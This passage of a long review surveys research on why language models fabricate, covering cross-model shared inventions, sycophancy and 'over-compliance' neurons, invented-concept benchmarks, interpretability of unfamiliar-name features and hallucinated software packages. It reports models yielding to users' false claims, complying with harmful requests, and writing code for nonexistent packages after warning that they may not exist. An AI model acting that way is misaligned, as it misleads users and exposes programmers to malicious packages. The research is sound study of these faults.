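If models draw their inventions from common patterns, different models should invent similar things. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having one model write a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept and mark one of the four options as correct. A question might ask which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". Another model then answered the question in a new conversation. Because the concept doesn't exist, none of the options is actually correct, and a model that picked at random would choose the marked option 25% of the time.

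Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families wrote 8,840 questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. For half of the questions, the writing model first composed a paragraph about the concept, which the answering model never saw. Excluding refusals, the answering models agreed with the writing model 86% of the time on these questions and 54% of the time on the rest. Claude 3 Opus refused unusually often, answering 87% of the questions written with a paragraph and 44% of the others.

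Some of the agreement comes from ordinary exam technique. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and scored 35% on those written without a paragraph and 55% on those written with one. For most of the models, the marked option was the longest in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option wouldn't produce 86%, and Zhou and colleagues saw similar results when the models answered freely, without options.

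The shared patterns probably come from pretraining. Mistral 7B also scored well before chat training, so chat training can't be their only source. Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B did not score well, so size alone isn't enough.

All of this suggests that models base their inventions on similar expectations about what a physics concept or a legal doctrine normally looks like. If so, when several models invent a winning condition for the stones game, they should mostly invent the same one.

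### Whether the pattern causes the error

A wrong answer can match a familiar pattern without the pattern having caused it. GPT-4 may have failed at base nine because base nine is harder. Hu and colleagues' scenarios offer only two options, so every mistake, even a random one, is the tempting option. Checking that the model knows the facts or has understood the rules excludes ignorance and misunderstanding as causes, but it doesn't exclude difficulty or random error.

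One way to address this is to compare patterns that differ in familiarity. GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16 and 60% in base 8, both common in computing, against 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9. Difficulty alone doesn't explain that order, since base 16 needs six extra digits and should be harder than base 9. But the comparison shows only that practice helps. Showing that base ten intruded would require counting how many of the wrong answers would have been right in base ten.

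Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame, the obvious measure of familiarity, from their Wikipedia page. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what this view predicts. GPT-5.2 at high thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. The researchers conclude that the relevant pattern is a specific link, such as the one between a person and an award. That is plausible, but without a count of those links, it explains away a test that the theory would otherwise have failed.

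The riddles provide a better control. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue verbatim. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 and 0.76 respectively. Difficulty alone would have lowered the odds for both versions. Memorizing a riddle doesn't make the error inevitable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Gemini still solved most of the altered ones.

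The most direct answer to the objection is to change the suspected cause inside the model, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did. They recorded a model's internal activity while it judged statements true or false, then subtracted the average for "false" from the average for "true" to get a direction that represents plausibility. They added or subtracted this direction while the model judged whether arguments were valid. In some of the later layers, this flipped a large share of the verdicts, although the arguments hadn't changed.

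The plausibility direction was much more similar to the validity direction than were the directions for two other either-or judgements, such as whether a request is harmful. This suggests that the direction doesn't just mean "yes", and so plausibility can change a logical verdict in these models. The experiment doesn't show that the rules of Nim can likewise change a model's answers about an invented game.

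An easier test of that would be to keep the rules of the stones game but have the players "flim" and "dorp" nonsense objects, much as Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words in their arguments. If the word "stones" leads the model to use the ending from Nim, that ending should become rarer. If the ending stays as common, the cause may be a more general pattern, perhaps that games in which players take things in turn usually end when nothing is left to take.

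## The view that models go along with the user

When a model lets Ana take again under the Keeper's clause, the obvious source of the answer is the user, who mentioned the clause as if it existed. A habit of guessing doesn't explain the answer well, because the rules already require her to pass. Nim doesn't explain it either, since it has no such clause.

Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study in which models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, although they had the knowledge to object. A closely related fault is *sycophancy*, in which a model gives up or distorts a correct answer to agree with the user.

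Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, go further and claim that yielding to the user and fabrication share a cause, which they call over-compliance. This is a tendency to satisfy the user's request even at the expense of truth or safety. Someone who asks a question expects an answer, so a model that invents one is also complying, much as people sometimes lie to meet others' expectations. The guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe would then be one result of this broader tendency. Gao and colleagues looked for the tendency in the models' individual neurons.

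### Finding the neurons

Each layer of a language model contains a block of thousands of neurons. For every token, a neuron produces a number, its activation, and multiplies its own fixed list of weights by that number. The block's output is the sum of all these lists. Gao and colleagues measure the contribution of neuron j at token t as

c(j, t) = ‖h(j, t)‖ / ‖h(t)‖

where h(j, t) is the list that the neuron adds, h(t) is the block's whole output, and the bars stand for length. If the output has length 10 and one neuron's part has length 0.2, its contribution is 0.02.

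To get examples of true and false answers, the researchers asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it got right every time and 1,000 it got wrong every time without declining to answer. This excluded answers that were wrong only because of randomness in how the model picks tokens. GPT-4o then marked the tokens containing the answer itself, such as a name, and the researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over those tokens and, separately, over the rest.

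Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from these averages whether an answer was false. Its training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, λ · Σ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive examples. Right answers and filler words were negative examples, so neurons that respond to any factual claim would have been of little use. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Depending on the model, there were between 1 and 35 of them in every 100,000 neurons.

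They tested the classifier on new trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as "volor pri octacap", an invented medicine whose manufacturer the model was asked to name. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
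| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The percentages are the share of answers the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier was trained on real trivia but also worked well on fabrications in most of the models. It failed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-Neurons did worse than random neurons, although Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting.

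The highest figures may overstate how well the method works. A truthful reply about a nonexistent medicine is presumably some kind of refusal, so the classifier only has to distinguish an invented name from a refusal. On trivia it has to distinguish wrong names from right ones, which look much more alike. The easier distinction would also explain how random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

### Turning the neurons up and down

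A neuron can predict false answers without causing them. To test for causes, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They then measured how often each model complied in four situations:

- The question had a false premise, for example that cats have feathers. Compliance meant answering without correcting it.
- The prompt included a passage that contradicted known facts. Compliance meant answering from the passage.
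- The user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Compliance meant changing to a wrong answer.
- The user asked for something harmful. Compliance meant providing it.

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from switching the neurons off to tripling their activity raised compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. For example, as the factor grew, Gemma-3-4B at first gave up more of its correct answers when challenged, then fewer.

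This is the best evidence for a shared tendency, but the test with the contradictory passage is a poor measure of it. The questions come from FaithEval, a benchmark that, according to *aiXamine* (2025), marks a model correct when it follows the passage. Gao and colleagues count the same answers as over-compliance. For an invented game, the user wants the model to follow the text in the prompt, even if it conflicts with what the model has learned about games. Turning these neurons down could therefore make a model *more* likely to replace the stones game's rules with those of Nim.

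The scaling may also disturb a model in ways unrelated to compliance. If the model's answers become less stable, it will change more of them when challenged. Gao and colleagues do not report scaling random neurons for comparison.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, made that comparison, but measured false answers instead of compliance. They identified H-Neurons separately for six kinds of task, including trivia, law and finding flaws in computer code, and scaled them in three small models. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, and no setting changed it by as much as one point. Scaling random neurons also had practically no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-Neurons are associated with hallucination but can't be used to change it. They count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even a wrong choice from a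 list, so the experiment doesn't isolate fabrication. Still, a common cause should affect both false answers and compliance, and so far only compliance has changed in the expected direction.

### Looking for the same neurons again

If a model has a fixed set of hallucination neurons, the search should find roughly the same set each time. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They ran the search separately on trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open), and compared the results.

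In Gemma, the trivia set had 10 neurons and the biomedical set had 8. They shared four of their 14 distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.29, which is far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. But the trivia and search-engine sets shared only one neuron, and the biomedical and search-engine sets shared none, so no neuron was in all three.

The search wasn't very stable within one set of questions either. Cavus and colleagues repeated it on five random resamples of the same data, and the average overlap between the resulting sets of neurons ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. This is probably because many neurons' activations rise and fall together. Of the 22 H-Neurons found in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the search had left out. The penalty on weights tends to keep one neuron from such a group, and small differences in the data can change which one. With another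 penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons were among the top-ranked ones.

Detection transferred much better. A classifier trained on trivia could pick out false answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.87. This is the probability that the classifier gives a random false answer a higher suspicion score than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. Vaddi and Vaddi got an average of only 0.56 when they trained classifiers on one of their six kinds of task and tested them on another. The difference makes sense, since all three of Cavus and colleagues' question sets ask for facts, while Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks are as different as classifying the tone of financial news and finding flaws in code.

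Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off, and Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. When they switched off random neurons from the same layers instead, accuracy was 48.2%. They take the statistically significant drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But the effect is small, and anyone hoping to reduce false answers would want accuracy to rise.

A small group of neurons can signal that an answer is probably false, but many other groups could do so too. Cavus and colleagues didn't test false premises, user disagreement or harmful requests, so their results don't show whether these neurons are linked to compliance. Their labels also mix fabrication with abstention. They counted a refusal as incorrect, so a question that a model declined all ten times went into the "hallucinated" group.

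### Yielding without fabricating

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) instead looked for separate mechanisms behind hallucination and sycophancy. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and found mostly different heads for the two behaviours in MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B. They then adjusted one behaviour and checked whether the other changed. On a scale where 100 means complete separation, MedGemma scored 79 and Gemma 50.

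These figures provide little evidence about fabrication, because in both conditions the user pushes a false claim. In one hallucination prompt, the user says that a patient's record lists Endocrinology and that the model's answer, Medicine, is wrong. In the matching sycophancy prompt, the user also insists on Endocrinology and tells the model to agree. If such similar messages involve different heads, the heads may be responding to the wording.

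The same researchers' comparison of 18 unmodified models is more useful. Each model had a patient record in its prompt and faced five levels of pressure, from a bare contradiction to the claim that a named doctor had verified the false entry. Each model took 150 tests, which covered 10 records and three kinds of prompt at every level of pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in, Claude Opus 5 gave in once and GPT-5.6 Sol gave in three times. Gemma-3-12B gave in to the bare contradiction in nine out of ten of the sycophancy tests.

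Yet Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hallucination rate of 92% on its factual questions. The model almost always stuck to the record when a user contradicted it, but it almost always gave an answer when it didn't have the right one. A single strong tendency to comply would have to be active when the model lacks an answer and nearly absent when a user contradicts the record. A shared cause is still possible, because the model can check a record in the prompt but can't check its memory. Still, the results show that developers can largely remove one fault while the other remains.

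Yielding to the user may involve more than one mechanism. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared cases where a model gave in on a fact with cases where it dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. For each kind, they computed a direction in the model's internal activity. The two directions were close together in Gemma-3-12B, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was −0.11. An experiment on one model therefore can't show how others work.

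*Epistemic Traps* (2026) also makes a theoretical case for treating hallucination and sycophancy as one problem, arguing that they have the same mathematical form. In both, the model pursues a stand-in for the real goal, which is fluency instead of accuracy in hallucination and agreement instead of honesty in sycophancy. This may describe well how training goes wrong, but training could teach a model to pursue the two stand-ins through separate mechanisms.

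### Why accepting a premise is normal

When people go along with each other in conversation, they are often just cooperating, though the same behavior in models has so far looked like a fault. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), compared a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. The score includes what the speakers currently take for granted, and it changes by a rule he called *accommodation*. If someone says something that requires a presupposition that isn't already in place, the presupposition comes into place at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects.

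For example, someone who hears that all Fred's children are asleep, and didn't know that Fred had any, will normally assume that he does. Insisting on confirming this first would be tiresome. By the same rule, a user who mentions the Keeper's clause brings it into the conversation, and a model that answers 9 is responding as an ordinary, helpful listener would.

There is even more reason to accept the clause than to accept that Fred has children. Assuming that Fred has children doesn't give him any, but the inventor of a game does decide its rules. Lewis discusses a similar case, in which a person with the proper standing names a ship and the ship has that name from then on.

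His comparison with baseball also shows the limit of accommodation. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, the batter has broken the rules, and the umpire doesn't add a ball to make the walk legal. A user describing the stones game may be inventing a rule or reporting a move. "Ana takes again" could be a new rule or an illegal move by a player who has to pass.

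Another limit concerns what listeners already believe. In MIT lecture notes on the paper, *Lewis*, the lecturer says that listeners might fill a gap with whatever a sentence requires, and asks whether they would also reject something they already believed. If a user's question included "since the youngest player starts", the presupposition would fill a gap, because the stones game has no rule about who starts. The Keeper's clause, however, conflicts with the rule that a player with exactly 7 stones must pass. Accepting the clause also affects more than Ana's turn, because Ben holds 7 stones too, and if he can use it, the deadlock at the end of the game disappears.

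### Making a rule and misreporting one

A user can stipulate a new rule for a game, but a user who misreports an existing rule is making a false claim about the conversation, even if they invented the game.

| What the user writes | What the user is doing | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| From now on, a player with 7 stones may take again. | Changing a rule | Ana may take again, which gives her 9. |
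| Since the youngest player starts, who begins, Ana (30) or Ben (40)? | Filling a gap | Ana begins. |
| My rules above let a player with 7 take again, don't they? | Misreporting a rule | No, that player must pass. |
| You told me that seven stones wins. | Misreporting the conversation | No, the rules don't say how to win. |

A model that agrees in the last two cases has made a mistake, because it can check the earlier messages. The user can still change the rule afterwards. With the Keeper's clause, the wording doesn't make clear whether the user is adding a rule or misremembering one, so the model should point out that the clause is new. Lewis's proviso allows this reply, since a listener who objects prevents the accommodation. In another of his examples, two people are planning a theft, and one keeps a getaway car out of the plan by suggesting mopeds.

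The model isn't as free as the user to stipulate rules. Lewis describes a relationship in which one person controls what another may do, and only the controlling person's words change what is allowed. When a user is inventing a game and has asked only for help with the rules, the model is fabricating if it states a rule as already in force. It can openly suggest a rule, which the user can then adopt. Neither the user nor the model can stipulate the law of a real country.

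These distinctions also affect how researchers should count sycophancy. Many studies count how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees, but *BASIL* (2025) points out that the change may be rational if the user's message contains real evidence. In the hospital tests, a doctor's claim about the "final chart" might refer to a newer document than the one in the prompt. The inventor of a game provides even better evidence by writing "No, I meant exactly 8", because only the inventor knows what they meant.

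*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) tested people and models on conditional sentences. People adjusted their judgements by degrees, depending on how probable a claim was and on the context. The models generally struggled to do this, although Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the human pattern.

A model can also be too reluctant to accept a premise. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson complains that models keep returning to whether a premise is true after the user has moved on to its consequences. For example, when asked what follows from a diagnosis, they go back to whether there was one. The complaint rests on Larson's own impressions, but the fault would be a nuisance to a game designer. Tests such as BullshitBench measure whether models object to nonsense, but a designer also needs a model that can accept "suppose a player with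 7 may take again" and work out what happens next.

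## Whether models notice that a concept does not exist

Suppose a user asks a chat model what the "Keeper's clause" is without ever having described the stones game. If the model makes up a meaning, it may have mistaken the phrase for something real, or it may have detected that the phrase was unfamiliar and answered anyway. A model would do the latter if training had taught it to guess or to go along with the user. Mistaking the phrase for something real fits better with the view that familiar patterns mislead models, because "keeper" and "clause" are both ordinary words in real rules.

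### How to make 62,411 things that don't exist

Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen built *PhantomBench* to test on a large scale whether models notice that a concept does not exist. It contains 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented entities, such as events and creative works, all made by recombining real names.

Their program makes a term by splicing parts of real words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then substitutes spliced words for half of the words in a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes an entity by joining a common pattern like "Battle for" to a rarer phrase like "Wagner".

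Jung and Gonen then searched for every name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. They discarded any name with a match, which removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. After they thinned out entities that shared the same pattern, 62,411 concepts remained. Some of these may be real, since Dolma doesn't contain everything and stops in 2023. But when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 2,260 of them with Google Search, it identified only 4.6% as real, and leaving those out barely changed the results.

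Some of the test questions ask directly whether the concept exists. Others assume it exists and ask what it means, when it originated or where it was discovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, and Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of replies that did not. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

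A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt, suggests another spelling or openly guesses from the parts of the word. The scoring is generous in also counting replies that assume the concept exists and merely decline to give the detail, such as a reply that "entermolecule chemistry" has no particular date of origin. However, some replies are harshly counted as fabrications when they aren't. For example, a model may respond to a question about "deathinducing excitation" by explaining the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the switch.

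### Denying that something exists, then explaining it

Six widely used open models answered questions about the full set. On average, they treated the concept as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The rates for questions about dates and places were about 22% and 29%.

The difference was largest for Gemma 3 12B, which called 46.5% of the concepts real but explained the meaning of 86.7%. It therefore explained at least 40% of the concepts in one conversation but would not call them real in another. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, it said that the accident took place in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

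Gemma 3 could often detect that something was wrong with the concept, so a lack of knowledge alone does not explain these fabrications. But the question "Does this term actually exist?" hints that the term might not, and may prompt a check that the model doesn't make when someone asks for a meaning. If so, the model fabricated meanings without first detecting a problem.

### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

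The table gives hallucination rates for some of the other models on a sample of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
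| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Larger models don't reliably fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), then rose again at 32 billion. The larger Llama explained almost twice as many invented terms as the smaller one, although the two come from different releases. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, did slightly worse on meanings than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

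The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, were good at saying that a term didn't exist but often failed to respond accordingly. *PhantomBench* cites AbstentionBench, an earlier test by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers many kinds of unanswerable questions. That test found that training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining. This fits the guessing explanation, which assumes that models get into the habit of answering because the questions they learn from nearly always have an answer.

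Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause in itself. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-OSS fabricated meanings in 41% of its finished answers, instead of 55%. But it ran out of space before answering about a fifth of the questions at that setting, and those answers might have included more fabrications.

Specializing a model in a field also had mixed effects. Averaged over the four basic questions, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B fabricated in 47% of its replies about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it is based on. But BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM (90% against 64%).

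### Unknown or nonexistent

Jung and Gonen also tested models on real concepts, both common ones (at least 500 matches in Dolma) and rare ones (at most 15). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare ones, but only at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. When models abstained, they expressed uncertainty, suggested alternatives and so on in nearly the same proportions for invented concepts as for rare ones.

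This suggests that models mostly detect unfamiliarity rather than nonexistence, which is expected because a model has no list of everything that exists. Lacking such a list also limits how well any model can do on this test from memory, because a model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would be wrong about many real diseases and small-town festivals.

The low rates in *PhantomBench* need careful interpretation, because a model could score perfectly by declining every question. None of the models did that, but the three that abstained most often on nonexistent concepts, Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models, also abstained more than most models on common real concepts.

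A reply that abstains can still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted the Delta Air train crash, but then falsely claimed that a Delta plane was grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, a 2026 study of how well models recognise people by name, found that one group of models often refused to describe people they didn't know, while another, the study's "fluent hallucinators", always produced a confident biography.

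Web search should help, because finding no results for a term is a good reason to doubt it. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helped in the public versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, but they didn't measure the effect. They point out that a search for a rare but real term may return a few pages that the model then misreads, and that hospitals and governments may not allow searches.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

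To find out whether a doubt arises before the model answers, researchers have to look inside it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ(x) · dⱼ

Here x is the list of numbers representing the state at one token, dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ(x) is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Nearly all aⱼ are zero at any one time. The directions often match something a person would recognise, and researchers call them features.

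Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored every feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones:

score = (share of unknown names on which it was active) − (share of known names on which it was active)

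A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The researchers chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, so it had to work for songs as well as cities. In Gemma 2 2B, this feature was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", the last presented as a Beatles song. A separate feature was active on the real versions of these names. The model's activations therefore distinguished unfamiliar names from known ones even when every word in the name was common.

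The feature also affects behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the model's state, Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and could no longer answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced them only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

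The dictionary came from a model that had not had chat training. The model therefore seems to learn to recognise names in pretraining, and chat training then connects unfamiliar names to refusals. These features are already active when the model reads the name, whereas Gao and colleagues found their H-Neurons by looking at completed answers.

Models don't always use the information they represent internally. When asked "Are you sure you know the player…?", Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature linked to undisclosed information that partly predicted which answers would be wrong (AUROC 0.73). They had excluded refusals, so this is evidence that models sometimes answer despite an internal sign of uncertainty.

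### When familiarity switches off a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such signals interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user talks to the assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. When the researchers activated these familiarity features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

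This mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated the familiarity features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though Haiku had no correct answer to give. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, the "can't answer" features became more active.

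In the Karpathy case, the familiar name weakened the model's doubt, so the model answered as if it knew the answer, without having to override a clear doubt. The same could happen with the Keeper's clause if the phrase looks enough like a real rule. In *PhantomBench*, models fabricated slightly more about concepts that looked more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2. Helmholtz HZI's *Understanding Fabrication* describes 200 invented names for bacterial strains, from the playful "Crimson Horizon" to the Latin-looking "Luminaricella splendens", which could be used to test this more directly.

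The account of Haiku is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Not every model refuses by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. It refused only questions about things more recent than its training data, and nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". It never refused questions about obscure older facts, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. A recent date, rather than doubt about the answer, seems to trigger its refusals.

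Kazei then shifted the model's internal state towards refusal just before it wrote its first word. At a strong enough setting, nearly all of 30 previously wrong answers opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words had about the same effect, so this direction seems to control how a reply starts rather than whether the model has the fact.

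Kazei also searched for a feature that marked wrong answers and found none. The evidence suggests that Qwen answers by default and fabricates when it lacks the fact. However, the search used a single dictionary that captured only about half of the variation in the model's states, so it could have missed such a feature. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Gemma 2 and Haiku, refusing 97.5% of the recent questions that it didn't get right. Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or refuses by default.

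A model's internal states may also contain information about problems other than unfamiliarity that its answers don't reflect. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, most of them contradictions, paradoxes or unresolved puzzles. A classifier trained on the model's internal states distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The model's answers reached 0.67. Lee did not change the internal states, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

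### False premises on a phone

Users see only a model's reply, which may show no sign of doubt. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested the on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple provides to app developers. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about the properties of things that don't exist. It answered 69.1% of them confidently and abstained or challenged the premise on the rest. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

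Three other small models confidently answered between 7% and 26% of the false-premise questions. They ran on a remote service, while Apple's model ran on a laptop, which may account for some of the difference. A general reluctance to refuse doesn't explain Apple's result, because Apple's model refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text and the others refused none.

Pandey and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. This excluded very few answers, since the model's average rating on factual questions was 98.8. They also trained a classifier to tell which confident answers were right, using 15 features a user could see, including length, hedging and the stated confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

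In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, abstaining whenever repeated answers disagreed worked much better. Confident answers to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%, though the method required more computing and produced fewer answers. Comparing replies therefore revealed uncertainty that no single reply showed. The model may still not have noticed the false premise, and may only have had no particular answer to give. The method would also miss any fabrication that the model repeats consistently, and Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that some fabrications are quite predictable.

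### Invented software packages

Programmers often ask models to write code that uses a named package, a piece of software that someone else has published. If the package doesn't exist and the model supplies an install command anyway, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it. In September 2026, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as stated. Some named a nonexistent package, and others required something mathematically impossible.

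A code hallucination here means code that relies on something that doesn't exist or can't be true, unlike an ordinary bug in code that uses real things. By this definition, the models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so they could have been much more cautious.

| Model size (parameters) | Impossible tasks | Plausible nonexistent things | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
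|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognising nonexistent packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3 did best on these with 50%, but it sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and never answered.

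Across all the models, the rate was 94% for nonexistent JavaScript packages and 14% for misspelled names of real packages. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with ones that look ordinary. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model can correct a misspelled name by recognising which real package the user meant, without working out that something doesn't exist.

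The replies themselves give the best evidence that models sometimes notice a problem and answer anyway. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code regardless. In 66% it gave no warning. These shares are approximate because the automatic judge and a human agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates gave a warning in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it.

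Models also hallucinated more often when requests were phrased as asking for examples for internal documentation (64%) than when they were phrased as coming from someone learning the language (43%). This gives some support to the view that models go along with the user, because the documentation request sounds as if the matter is already settled. But each request had only one wording, so the harder requests may have got the documentation wording more often by chance.

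Models can probably recognise an impossible task more easily than a missing package, because they can work out the conflict in the task from what they already know. They can't work out that a package is missing from a registry this way, so they need a complete list or a search. An invented game is closer to the impossible task if the user has supplied all of its rules, because the model can then check whether the prompt contains a particular rule, such as the Keeper's clause.

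## Whether models can reason over rules they have just been given

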